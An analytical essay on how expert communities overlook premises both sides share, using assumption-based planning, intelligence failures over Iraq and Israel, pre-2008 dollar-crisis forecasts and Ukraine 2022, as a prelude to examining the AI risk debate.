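# How expert communities miss load-bearing premises, and whether the AI risk debate does too

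## What makes a premise load-bearing, shared and unexamined

For much of the twentieth century, doctors disputed whether stress or diet did more to cause stomach ulcers. Both camps took for granted that bacteria could not live in stomach acid. But in the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium causes most ulcers.

A *premise* is a proposition that a conclusion depends on. Any long argument has dozens, and most could be false without much harm. A premise is *load-bearing* if its falsity would substantially change the conclusion or the plan built on it. It is *vulnerable* if it could plausibly be false, or become false, within the period that matters. It is *shared* if the opposing sides of a debate both accept it, so neither has a reason to attack it. The premise that the stomach is sterile was all three. Doctors who believed it treated ulcers with rest, bland food and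 drugs against acid, and switched to antibiotics once they gave it up.

An *unexamined* premise is one that nobody has tested for the question at hand, even if people have written it down many times. Experts are good at finding mistakes in one another's arguments, so their agreement usually counts as evidence. Their agreement on a premise that none of them has checked is much weaker evidence, but to outsiders the two kinds of agreement look the same.

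### Dewar's two tests

The term "load-bearing" came into this subject from military planning. James Dewar, a mathematician at the research institute RAND, recounts in his book *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) that he and Morlie Levin began work in 1987 on a planning problem for the U.S. Army. The Army wanted to know what its doctrine should look like up to thirty years ahead, and its planners had been extending present trends into the future. Dewar and Levin started instead from the assumptions in the Army's existing plans. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) set out the general method in a report also called *Assumption-Based Planning*. The method runs from listing the assumptions to choosing *signposts*, which are observable events, named in advance, that would show a premise is failing.

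Two separate tests identify the assumptions worth watching. An assumption is "important", in the 1993 wording, if its negation would significantly change what the organisation does or plans to do. It is vulnerable if a plausible event would make it fail within the planning horizon, the furthest date the planners consider. The second test needs this time limit because every assumption is vulnerable over an unlimited period.

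Dewar and colleagues warned readers that they were not using "important" in its usual sense. They counted an assumption as important only if plans would have to change should it prove false. The Army expected to fight alongside allies and had spent a great deal of money and effort preparing to do so, but this assumption failed the test because the Army's plans would stay the same if it had to fight alone. The assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective passed, because the whole concept of operations would be in trouble without effective ones. Dewar's 2002 book replaced "important" with "load-bearing" and used the example of planning a dinner for two to show how a load-bearing assumption differs from a vulnerable one. The assumption that the guest is free that evening is load-bearing whoever the guest is, but it is very vulnerable on a first date and fairly safe on a spouse's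 birthday.

Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions in the Army's draft doctrine, 15 stated and eight implicit. Of the nine they printed as a sample, they judged that only the implicit ones arguably met the test of importance. This is no more than a hint that important assumptions tend to go unstated, because it comes from one document judged by the people who designed the method. But it is a reasonable hint, since the drafters had presumably given some thought to what they wrote down.

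They deliberately define an assumption without regard to whether it is true. "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" looks like a fact, but they treat it as a judgment because somebody arrived at the number by indirect means. They expected the greatest disruption from judgments that an organisation had come to treat as facts. Dewar later wrote that the original assumptions behind a successful plan are absorbed into routine and can become "unchallengeable because they are accepted by everyone in the organization". The same thing can happen in a public debate, across organisations that agree on little else.

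*A taxonomy of assumptions* (Dewar, 2002) limits the term "assumption" to judgments about the future that underlie an organisation's plans. Premises are broader in this respect, because a diagnosis or an intelligence estimate also rests on claims about the present, which may already be false.

### Load and vulnerability as numbers

The tests of 1993 are questions with yes-or-no answers. Probabilities turn them into matters of degree. Write P(conclusion | premise true) for the probability of the conclusion supposing that the premise is true. Then:

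load = P(conclusion | premise true) − P(conclusion | premise false)

vulnerability = P(premise false)

Suppose a town's engineers conclude that its reservoir will last through next summer, and put the overall probability at 0.88. Every number in this example is invented.

| Premise | Chance the water lasts if the premise is true | Chance if it is false | Load | Vulnerability | Load × vulnerability |
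|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dam will stand | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Households will use no more water than last year | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| The town upstream will take only its agreed share | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The most worrying premise is the agreement with the town upstream. The premise about the dam bears the most load but is no cause for concern. The one about household use is the most likely to fail, but its failure would do little damage.

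The last column, load times vulnerability, is the amount by which people overstate their confidence in the conclusion when they treat the premise as certain. The overall probability of the conclusion is an average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely the premise is to be true or false. That average equals P(conclusion | premise true) minus load times vulnerability. An engineer who never thinks about the town upstream will put the chance at 0.95 when it ought to be 0.88.

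If the engineers spend the winter arguing about household use and settle the matter completely, the probability that the water lasts moves to 0.90 or 0.80. Meanwhile, they all accept that the town upstream will keep its word. If it does not, the probability falls to 0.25. They may also have misjudged how likely the town is to break its word. If the vulnerability is 0.40 rather than 0.10, the chance that the water lasts was only 0.67 all along, and settling the argument about household use would not have revealed this.

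The measure registers any statistical connection, so a premise that tends to be true when the conclusion is true will show a load even if the argument never uses it. Someone still has to read the argument to see what it depends on. Load is negative if the conclusion becomes more likely when the premise fails, in which case only its size matters. If a second, independent argument supports the conclusion, the conclusion loses little probability when one premise fails. Loads cannot simply be added, because two premises may fail together. For most questions of interest, no record gives P(conclusion | premise false), so the loads are estimates, useful mainly for ranking premises and for getting people to say how far they would change their minds.

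### Cruxes, presuppositions and unconceived alternatives

A shared premise is easy to confuse with three other things, and methods that find one of them may do nothing to find it.

A *crux* is a premise that the sides dispute and that would change at least one side's mind if it were settled. In 2016 the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, described a method called double crux. Two people who disagree about a statement A look for a second statement B, preferably a more concrete one, that they also disagree about. B must be a statement such that if either person changed their mind about it, they would also change their mind about A. In CFAR's example, A is that pupils should wear uniforms, and B is that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes. Both people accept that A is true if B is true and false if B is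 false, which gives B the maximum load of 1. But because the method requires the two to disagree about B, it can't find premises they share. For example, both may take it for granted that the school can enforce a uniform, so neither has any reason to bring it up.

Some premises are part of the question itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* gives the definition of the logicians Belnap and Steel (1976): a question presupposes a statement if the question can have no true answer unless the statement is true. "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?" presupposes that the country had exactly one president that year. If a presupposition is false, every direct answer is wrong, and the only useful response is to correct the question. But a question can still have a true answer when a premise shared by the people debating it is false. The reservoir will either last or not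 even if the town upstream has broken its agreement, and one of the quarrelling engineers may turn out to be right by luck.

The philosopher R. G. Collingwood thought that some presuppositions cannot be tested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robin George Collingwood* gives the example of a physician who prescribes aspirin. The physician presupposes that aspirin will make the patient sweat, which research could overturn. The physician also presupposes that a cause is something people can produce or prevent, and could not practise medicine without doing so. Collingwood called the second kind of presupposition absolute, and denied that it is true or false. The premises that mislead expert communities are like the one about aspirin, because somebody could have checked them.

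A premise can also exclude possibilities that nobody has thought of. Asking whether light is a swarm of particles or a wave in a medium presupposes that it is one of the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes the physicist Pierre Duhem, who asked whether light was "forbidden to be anything else at all". Duhem could doubt that the list was complete without having a third theory to add. Kyle Stanford, the philosopher who wrote the entry, calls such theories unconceived alternatives and argues from history that they should be taken seriously. Mechanics passed from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton to the theories of today, and at each stage the available evidence also strongly supported the later theories, which no one had yet conceived. If that is typical of science, present theories probably have unconceived rivals too.

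The inference is disputed. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, considers the objection that individual scientists' failure to think of a rival theory does not amount to a failure of science as a whole. Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, argues that the likelihood of a missed rival depends on how the scientific community is organised and how long its theory has existed. If Dellsén is right, a small, young field is more likely to have missed a rival than a large, old one.

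People who write down a shared premise can ask what would follow if it were false, but they can't list an alternative that no one has conceived. The most they can do is notice that they are assuming their list of options is complete, and judge how vulnerable that assumption is.

### Four ways to miss a premise

Load and vulnerability describe the premise itself, not how a whole community comes to overlook it. That can happen in at least four ways, which can occur together.

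A premise may influence which evidence people gather. A doctor who believes the stomach is sterile has little reason to look for bacteria there, and will attribute any that turn up to contamination. Evidence that fits the premise then accumulates, and the amount of it reassures everybody. Intelligence analysts who believed in 2002 that Iraq was hiding weapons were in a similar position. More evidence of the same kind does not help test the premise, because the premise has already influenced what people collect.

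A premise may go unexamined because the capable people are working on a different question, without anyone defending it or bending the evidence to suit it. The engineers who argue about household use are not wrong about it. They might discover their problem with one phone call to the town upstream, but making that call is no one's job.

In other cases everyone knows the premise and has stated it, but they underestimate its vulnerability and treat it as almost certain. If the engineers had put the chance of a broken agreement at 0.01 when it was really 0.40, they would have announced a probability of about 0.94 that the water would last, instead of 0.67. Listing the premise would not correct this error, because it was already listed, so someone has to check where the 0.01 came from.

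The last way is the hardest to see, because the premise is hidden in the arithmetic. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the town has three emergency pumps and that each has a 10 per cent chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, we can multiply their chances, so the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. But suppose all three run off one power line, which is down 5 per cent of the time. Each pump can still have the same 10 per cent record, but the chance of losing all three is now slightly above 5 per cent, about fifty times the first figure. Engineers call a single fault that defeats several safeguards at once a *common-cause failure*. Forecasts can fail in the same way when several forecasters who seem to confirm one another have relied on the same mistaken source. Checking each pump or forecaster separately will not reveal the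 false premise that their failures are independent, because each may be exactly as reliable as its record suggests.

### The AI risk debate

The *AI risk debate* is the dispute over whether advanced AI could cause a civilisation-scale catastrophe. The fear, broadly, is that developers will build systems more capable than people at most of the things that give people control of their own affairs, before they know how to make those systems pursue what developers or users intend. Making a system do this is called *alignment*, and the sides disagree about how hard it is and what would happen if developers got it wrong. Some doubters think such powerful systems are far off. Others expect developers to find and fix faults as they appear, as engineers have with other machines, or see no reason to think a capable system would try to seize power or could succeed. Among those who are worried, some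 mainly fear what the systems will do on their own, and others mainly fear what people will do with them.

People who work on these questions already use Dewar's metaphor. The Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, has an entry titled *flag the load bearing premises*. It imagines a critic who objects that an AI safety scheme will go wrong in some respect, and a defender who answers that it will be fine because of two further propositions. The entry advises the defender to point out that the answer depends on those propositions, especially if many people doubt them. This is sound advice for disputed premises, but it helps less when the critic and defender both believe the proposition, because neither faces anyone who doubts it.

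## Premises that decide which evidence is gathered: Iraq in 2002, Israel in 1973 and 2023

Intelligence agencies can go wrong in the same way as the doctors who thought the stomach was sterile. The agencies' mistakes are unusually well documented because governments often hold inquiries after a war or a surprise attack.

The trouble usually starts with a reasonable hypothesis. Analysts know that a government hid weapons in the past, so they suppose it is hiding some now. They take this for granted when they ask the people who run spies, satellites and listening stations to find out where the weapons are, who makes them and how many there are. Reports that fit the hypothesis accumulate, and analysts can attribute the rest to concealment, since a government with hidden weapons would also deny having them.

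That last step is a mistake about probability. Evidence supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose a government with hidden weapons would deny having them 99 times in 100, and a government without any would deny it just as often. A denial should then leave the analysts exactly as confident as before. An empty search, however, must make them less confident if finding a weapon would have made them more so. The drop may be small if the government is good at hiding things, but an empty search can't support the hypothesis.

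### Iraq in 2002

In October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq, the American intelligence agencies set out their joint view in a National Intelligence Estimate. They judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme and could build a bomb by the end of the decade. They also judged that it had biological weapons and mobile plants for making them, and that it had resumed making chemical weapons and probably held up to 500 tonnes of them.

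After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no evidence that Iraq had tried to revive its nuclear programme after 1991. It also found no biological weapons stockpiles, no mobile plants to make them, and no substantial chemical weapons stockpiles. The agencies had been right that some of Iraq's missiles exceeded the range the United Nations allowed, but about little else.

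The WMD Commission (2005), in *Case Study: Iraq*, explained to the president how this had happened. The commissioners did not blame the analysts for initially suspecting that Iraq had weapons. Iraq had used chemical weapons, deceived inspectors and never accounted for stocks it once declared. The agencies also remembered discovering in 1991 that they had badly underestimated its nuclear work. But the hypothesis "hardened into a presumption", and analysts began to require proof that Iraq did *not* have weapons. Some treated information that contradicted the presumption as further evidence of concealment.

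In December 2000, two years after the inspectors left, the agencies still saw no sign that Iraq had taken major steps to rebuild its nuclear programme. They began to change their minds in March 2001, when they learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a high-strength aluminium alloy.

### The aluminium tubes

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it at very high speed inside a tube called a rotor. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency concluded that Iraq wanted the tubes for rotors, and the estimate called the purchase "compelling evidence" of a revived programme. The Department of Energy, which has most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought Iraq more probably wanted them as casings for its 81-millimetre rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed with the Department of Energy.

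Judging whether the tubes would work in a centrifuge was technically hard. Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that centrifuges made with them could enrich uranium, but inefficiently. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges to make one bomb a year, but was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. The Department of Energy pointed out that no country seeking a bomb had ever run so many. A CIA contractor spun the tubes to test their strength, and the agencies argued over what the results meant.

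It was much easier to check whether the tubes suited rockets. They had the same dimensions and alloy as the tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The Department of Energy had published the dimensions in August 2001. Yet the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, whose expert opinion made the CIA more confident, judged it highly unlikely that Iraq wanted the tubes for rockets. The centre's two main rocket analysts later said they had not known the dimensions of Iraq's rocket.

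Iraq had probably copied that rocket from an Italian one, the Medusa, and a CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's specifications. The CIA refused in early September 2002, on the grounds that it had already judged the tubes were for centrifuges. It did not obtain the specifications until well after the invasion began. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, analysts at the Army's centre called this "a poorly disguised cover story", although Iraq would have said the same thing if the tubes really were for rockets.

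The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the tubes were for rockets, though it found some inconsistencies. Iraq had accepted lower-quality, home-made tubes for the same rockets, so it was odd that it had demanded such exact manufacturing from foreign suppliers. The group's explanation was that Iraqi engineers had tightened the specifications because they were under pressure to improve the rockets' accuracy and afraid of blame. The CIA's analysts had some reason to find the order strange, but they settled on an explanation too quickly.

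The agencies that were right about the tubes still accepted much of the wider case against Iraq. The Department of Energy agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but its conclusion barely depended on the tubes. It relied on attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, efforts to reassemble nuclear scientists, activity at suspect sites, and reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. The machines had ordinary industrial uses, and the agencies later withdrew the reports about uranium from Niger because they were based on forged documents. Only the State Department's bureau rejected both the claim about the tubes and the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its programme, and even its analysts allowed that the evidence might indicate "at most, a limited Iraqi nuclear reconstitution effort". Neither agency dissented from the judgment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

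Anyone following the dispute would have seen well-informed people arguing fiercely over wall thicknesses and rotor speeds, and could easily have assumed that they had examined the rest of the case just as carefully.

### What the collectors were looking for

The CIA also commissioned a review from a team of retired senior intelligence officers, known as the Kerr Group. In *Collection and Analysis on Iraq*, Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that the agencies had used their collection to fill in details about weapons programmes and follow their progress, rather than to find out whether the programmes were continuing.

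The clearest example is a list of intelligence needs that the CIA director's centre for weapons intelligence published at about the time of the estimate. The list described in great detail what was still unknown about Iraq's weapons. So many unknowns might have led somebody to ask why an active programme had left so few traces, but Kerr and colleagues found that the gaps raised no doubts about the prevailing view.

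They also named subjects that collectors had neglected, including how nearly twenty years of war and ten years of sanctions had affected Iraq. Former senior officials told the Iraq Survey Group that, in the conditions of 2002, Iraq could not have rebuilt a nuclear programme even if someone had given the order. Information about the state of the country might therefore have counted against the premise, but people looking for weapons would not have thought to request it.

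Analysts also had less evidence than they thought. Reports from American spies often described the same source in different ways, so analysts believed several people had confirmed a story that only one had told. Nearly all the evidence on mobile biological weapons plants came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The WMD Commission found that CIA analysts gave his reports too much weight because they matched what the analysts already believed.

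It's hard to say how much more the agencies would have learned by asking better questions. Kerr and colleagues warn that no one can convincingly show the absence of weapons in a country whose rulers are secretive and obstructive. A collection plan designed to test the premise would probably have raised doubts rather than settled the question, but doubt would have been an improvement on what the agencies told the president.

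### Israel in 1973

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise. Israeli military intelligence had believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range aircraft that could strike airfields deep inside Israel, and missiles that could reach Israeli cities and so deter Israel from bombing the Egyptian interior. Intelligence officers also believed that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israelis call this set of beliefs "the conception".

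The view was sensible when they formed it. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had been asking the Soviet Union for these weapons, and Israel knew this from a well-placed Egyptian source. The premise was roughly true until late 1972, when Sadat decided to fight without the weapons. His new plan was to send the army across the Suez Canal and hold a strip of the far bank under the protection of anti-aircraft missiles, so Egypt did not need to destroy the Israeli air force on the ground.

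Israeli officers were waiting for the aircraft to arrive as a warning of war, but that would have signaled a different kind of war from the one Egypt was planning. While they waited, they watched the Egyptian army gather along the canal and mistook it for an exercise, as Egypt had hoped.

Israel set up the Agranat Commission, led by the president of its Supreme Court, to investigate. According to Al Majalla's *The fight over Israel’s October 7 inquiry* (2026), the commission heard 58 witnesses over 140 sessions that winter. It concluded that military intelligence had received plenty of warning but had misread it because its officers held dogmatically to the conception and had not re-examined it as circumstances changed.

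In its interim report of April 1974, the commission called for the removal of David Elazar, the chief of staff; Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence; and Shmuel Gonen, the head of Southern Command. It declined to judge the prime minister and the defence minister, on the grounds that a minister could reasonably rely on the generals.

The commission was also troubled that the research division of military intelligence had become the only body assessing threats for the state. It recommended stronger analytical units in the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and in the Foreign Ministry. Military intelligence gained its own small team, Ipcha Mistabra (Aramaic for "the opposite is plausible"), to argue against the prevailing view.

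### Israel in 2023

Ipcha Mistabra still existed fifty years later, and Israeli intelligence officers knew the story of the conception. On 7 October 2023, Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed Gaza, invaded southern Israel and killed about 1,200 people. The prevailing view in Israeli intelligence had been that Hamas was deterred and that its leader in Gaza, Yahya Sinwar, wanted a long-term arrangement rather than a war.

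There was evidence for this, since Hamas had recently stayed out of fighting between Israel and Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group in Gaza. But Hamas would also have stayed out if it had been saving its forces for a surprise attack, so its restraint was weaker evidence than it seemed.

Israel also had a copy of the plan, which the army called "Jericho Wall". According to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* (2026), Israel discovered an outline in 2018 and a detailed version in May 2022. The German broadcaster DW reported that the army's 2025 inquiry found that Hamas had considered carrying out the plan in May 2021, and that military intelligence did not know of the plan at the time. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the inquiry meant the detailed version.

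Ynetnews reported that most of the senior officers who discussed the plan saw it as a guide for building up forces, not as something Hamas was about to do. The most extreme scenario Southern Command had prepared for involved several dozen attackers crossing the border at six to eight points, far fewer than in the plan. The General Staff considered rockets the main threat from Gaza, and most intelligence resources went to them, partly because of shortcomings in earlier rounds of fighting. As with Iraq, the prevailing idea of the threat influenced which evidence people gathered.

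A non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, warned that Hamas was preparing to carry out the plan. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer* (2026) reports that the division's intelligence officer told her it was a "completely imaginary scenario". She raised the matter again at the end of September, and he decided to discuss it after the holiday of Sukkot. Hamas attacked on Simchat Torah, the festival that closes the holiday.

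In the weeks before the attack, the army set up red teams to challenge the premise that Hamas was deterred. They reported at the end of September and largely agreed with it. The teams presumably had to rely on what the intelligence services had already collected, which may well have led them to the same conclusion. However, Israel's Channel 12 reported in January 2024 that one appointed sceptic, the head of Ipcha Mistabra, had issued four warnings of a coming confrontation in the three weeks before the attack.

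The army published the results of its internal inquiries during 2025. That November, a panel of former officers led by a retired general, Sami Turgeman, released a review of 25 of the inquiries. The panel identified six main causes of the disaster. According to Lappin's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness* (2025), these included severe failures in the "perception of reality" about Gaza and Hamas and a "lack of engagement" with Jericho Wall.

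The panel also thought poorly of many of the inquiries it reviewed. The Times of Israel's *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF's handling of intel on Hamas attack* reports that the army had not investigated the intelligence about Jericho Wall. The army gave that task to another retired general, Roni Numa, whose inquiry was still under way in July 2026. "We failed to realize that we did not understand Hamas," Numa said that month, as quoted in Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026). He was also shocked to learn that some officers had thought speech-to-text software could replace people who understood Arabic and the culture of its speakers.

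Numa's mandate does not cover politicians, and Israel has not yet held a state commission like Agranat's. On 25 November 2026 the Israeli parliament voted 65 to 50 in a preliminary reading for a bill to create one. The bill needs three more readings, according to The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026).

Such a commission would have to establish how many people accepted the premise. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu published a 55-page account of the events leading to the attack. *The document Netanyahu published is full of lies and distortions* (Bergman and Robovitz, 2026, in Hebrew) contends that the Mossad had judged that Hamas was *not* deterred, and that the invasion plan did reach Netanyahu. If the article is right, the premise dominated military intelligence and army planning, but the Israeli services as a whole did not share it.

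### Failures of collection, deployment and command

Some things went wrong for reasons other than mistaken premises. Spies failed to obtain information, officers failed to pass it on, and generals left borders thinly defended. Defenders of the analysts can fairly ask whether the inquiries blamed beliefs for these other failures. One way to judge is to ask what would have changed without the mistaken premise.

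Intelligence collection on Iraq was poor. The agencies gave North Korea and Iran higher priority until late 2002, and only a handful of Saddam Hussein's advisers knew that he had ended some of the programmes. The WMD Commission accepted that even access to one of those advisers would have left doubts. Agencies with no fixed view might therefore also have failed to discover the truth, but they could have reported that they did not know. Poor collection does not explain why the actual agencies were so confident.

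This defence fails altogether for the tubes, because the relevant facts were available and the CIA turned down a chance to get more. It is stronger for Curveball. Defense Department officials failed to vet him, and before the war intelligence leaders failed to tell the secretary of state, Colin Powell, who was preparing a speech to the United Nations, of serious doubts about him. Those would have been serious failures whatever anyone believed about Iraq.

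The surprise of 1973 was a failure of judgment. Poor intelligence collection is a weak excuse, since the Agranat Commission found that the warnings had arrived. The one important gap in collection probably came from the conception itself. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph argues in *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005) that Zeira, confident that there would be no war, left special listening devices in Egypt switched off for most of the final days before the attack, while other leaders thought they were on. Poor deployment helps to explain the losses of the first days. Israel had a few hours' warning on the morning of the attack, but its forces on the canal were still badly placed when the Egyptians crossed.

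The objection is strongest for 2023. Ynetnews' *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas’ Oct. 7 plan* reports that the head of the army's Operations Division never received a briefing on Jericho Wall and heard of unusual activity in Gaza only at 2:30 on the morning of the attack. It also reports that the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, first heard of the plan two weeks into the war. Some of the senior officers who saw the plan in the year before the attack did not know that its core dated from 2018. People familiar with the inquiry's discussions told Ynetnews that if commanders had known this, Southern Command might have requested and received more troops.

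More troops might have saved many lives even if every general had still believed that Hamas was deterred. An army can guard a border against an attack it thinks unlikely, just as people insure houses they do not expect to burn down. The failures to share the plan and to defend the border therefore deserve a good part of the blame, separately from the mistaken belief.

Officers may not have passed the plan upwards because they thought it was a fantasy, in which case the premise contributed to this lapse too. That is plausible, but any lapse could too easily be explained this way. Analysts of Iraq went wrong by adopting a theory that could fit any fact, and attributing every failure to a premise would repeat their mistake. Numa's inquiry may be able to establish why the plan did not reach the chief of staff, including whether those who held it back did so out of disbelief.

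## Attention spent on a different question: the expected dollar crisis, Ukraine in 2022 and bank stress tests

The Iraq analysts studied their evidence closely and misread it. Experts can also miss a premise without misreading any evidence, because they are working on a different question. The engineers, for example, argued about household water use, and nobody phoned the town upstream.

An expert community has limited people, conferences and research budgets, and an active dispute takes up most of them. People make their reputations by settling it, and each side checks the other's work. Checking a premise that everyone accepts brings no such reward. If the premise belongs to another profession's field, both sides can reasonably assume that someone in that profession is checking it.

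When experts miss a false premise because their attention is on a different question, the facts that would refute it are often in the files of people whom nobody in the debate consults. An outsider can sometimes check for them. Over Iraq, by contrast, the premise had influenced intelligence collection, and such facts were missing or analysts had explained them away.

### The dollar crisis that economists expected

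Before 2008, many leading macroeconomists expected a dollar crisis. The United States imported far more than it exported and borrowed the difference from abroad, much of it from Asian governments that were accumulating American debt. Economists called this pattern "global imbalances" and argued about how long it could last. They expected that if foreign governments stopped buying American debt or began to sell it, the dollar would fall and American interest rates would jump.

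Tooze (2018), in *Macroeconomics Predicted the Wrong Crisis*, points out that the people giving these warnings were influential. Some predicted a chaotic meltdown. Paul Krugman saw advantages in a cheaper dollar but still expected a hard time. Other economists thought Asian governments would go on buying dollars for years because doing so kept their own currencies cheap.

Hardly anyone on either side of this argument questioned whether the large American and European banks were sound. In 2008 lenders stopped trusting those banks, and lending between banks nearly collapsed. China did not sell its American bonds. Frightened investors wanted the safety of US government debt, and the dollar rose as the crisis got worse.

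Before the financial crisis, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world economy for its member countries, spent much of its effort on the dollar. A later review by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, covering 2004 to mid-2007, found repeated warnings about a disorderly fall in the dollar and, later, about inflation from rising commodity prices. The Fund gave much less thought to banks' balance sheets, and did not discuss declining American mortgage lending standards until the financial crisis had begun. It praised the United States for its light-touch financial regulation and advised other rich countries to follow the American and British example.

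In 2006 and 2007 the Fund brought China, the euro area, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the United States together to discuss how to reduce the imbalances. A team of the Fund's financial experts wrote a background paper for these talks on what a disorderly adjustment would do to American and European finance. The paper outlined a systemic crisis, but nobody followed it up. A second round of talks, on the financial sector, never took place because too few of the countries concerned wanted it.

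The Fund's advice to Washington shows the harm this did. The United States needed foreign money to cover its deficit, so the Fund recommended a smaller budget deficit and continued financial innovation to attract that money. Encouraging innovation was reasonable if the banks were sound and innovation was spreading risk safely. Neither was true, so the innovation meant to attract foreign money worsened the neglected problem in the banks.

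Fund staff had an excuse for not checking, because national regulators had information about individual banks that the Fund lacked, and the staff doubted that they had the resources to analyse it anyway. They relied on the regulators and adopted their confidence.

Some people inside the Fund did question the premise. Its financial stability reports listed many of the risks, several members of its board rejected the optimistic forecasts, and its chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, warned publicly in 2005. None of this changed the Fund's main message. The evaluators attributed this largely to a belief that new financial products had moved risk off the banks' books. Concern about the dollar is therefore only part of the explanation, because the Fund also thought it had a good reason not to look at the banks.

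Better data on the imbalances would not have revealed the danger in the banks. As Tooze explains, economists treated flows of finance as the counterpart of flows of trade, so they looked at the net amount one country borrowed from another. Suppose a European bank borrows $1 billion from American investors for a few months and spends it on American mortgage bonds. A billion dollars leaves the United States and a billion comes back, so the net flow is zero. But the bank must soon repay its lenders, and may find no buyers for the bonds. Banks in London and New York did this on an enormous scale, while America's trade deficit with the euro area stayed modest.

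Brad Setser, one of the economists who had warned about the dollar, defends the warnings in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The (almost) dollar crisis of 2007*. He argues that something like a dollar crisis happened in 2007 and that few people noticed. Private investors went from putting about $200 billion a year, net, into long-term American assets to withdrawing a net $350 billion a year. Together with the trade deficit, this left a gap of close to a trillion dollars. The dollar weakened against the euro, and central banks in emerging economies then filled the gap by buying dollars in unprecedented quantities.

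Ten years after the crisis, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Three Sudden Stops and a Surge*, Setser added that the dollar rallied only in late 2008, largely because Americans were bringing their own money home. He also described how the imbalances were connected to the banks. Asian central banks were willing to hold dollars but not to lend to American households taking out second mortgages, so banks borrowed the central banks' dollars and bought packages of household debt. This chain of lending broke where private investors had to bear the risk that households would default.

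Setser makes a good case that the imbalances helped cause the crisis, and he freely admits that he and his colleagues misjudged where the system would break. But his account also makes their oversight more serious. If the United States could finance its deficit only with the help of fragile banks, then the banks' soundness was load-bearing for the dollar debate itself. Nobody could judge whether foreigners would keep lending to America without knowing whether the banks in between would survive.

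Tooze allows that the forecasters' warnings may be why Henry Paulson, the treasury secretary, took such trouble to reassure Beijing during the financial crisis. If so, the forecasters may deserve credit for helping to prevent the dollar crisis they predicted, even though its absence makes their forecast look bad.

### Ukraine in 2022

In the winter of 2021–22, governments and commentators argued about whether Russia would invade Ukraine. American intelligence agencies concluded that it would and, unusually, published their findings. They were right, though many analysts and many people in Kyiv had found their conclusion hard to believe.

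Most participants in the argument, including the agencies, accepted that if Russia attacked, its army would soon defeat Ukraine's. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Instead, Ukrainian forces drove the Russians back from Kyiv after a few weeks. Later that year they retook much of the territory around Kharkiv, and then the city of Kherson.

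At a Senate hearing in May 2022, Senator Angus King asked the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, how the agencies could have been so wrong about this. Berrier answered that they had done a great job of predicting what Russia would do. "So we were really focused on the Russian forces at the time," he began, and King interrupted to say that they had been wrong about the Russian forces too. Berrier was defending the agencies' premise by pointing out that they had been right about the disputed question of what Russia would do.

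Cohen and O'Brien (2024), two scholars of strategy, examined the mistake in *The Russia-Ukraine War*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. They collected 181 publications, mostly think-tank reports and articles in major newspapers and magazines, and sorted them by their assessments of the Russian military, the Ukrainian military and the likely course of a war. They then discussed their findings at three workshops with intelligence analysts, historians and former officials. They used no classified material, so their account of the intelligence agencies comes from public testimony and the press.

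Cohen and O'Brien found remarkable consensus among the 10 to 20 analysts whom journalists and governments consulted most. Analysts predicted that Russia could surround or seize Kyiv in days and defeat Ukraine's regular army in weeks. One told a newspaper that Russia could devastate the Ukrainian forces in the east within 30 or 40 minutes. In a January 2022 article on the defence website War on the Rocks, one writer argued that the question was not what Russia could do militarily, "since the answer is almost anything", but what kind of operation might bring lasting political gains.

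Analysts paid the least attention to the Ukrainian side. Major think tanks had published fewer than five reports that looked at a possible war from Ukraine's point of view, all in the last weeks or months before the invasion. Cohen and O'Brien found almost no analyst who had identified as a specialist on Ukraine. Yet the two armies had been fighting in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, since 2014, and Russia had taken no more territory there since 2015, mainly because the Ukrainian army had improved. Analysts mentioned the improvement but did not change their forecasts.

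They also applied some tests to one side only. They often cited corruption as a weakness of the Ukrainian state but almost never considered that it might have weakened the Russian army. Few examined Russian logistics, which broke down in many ways once the invasion began.

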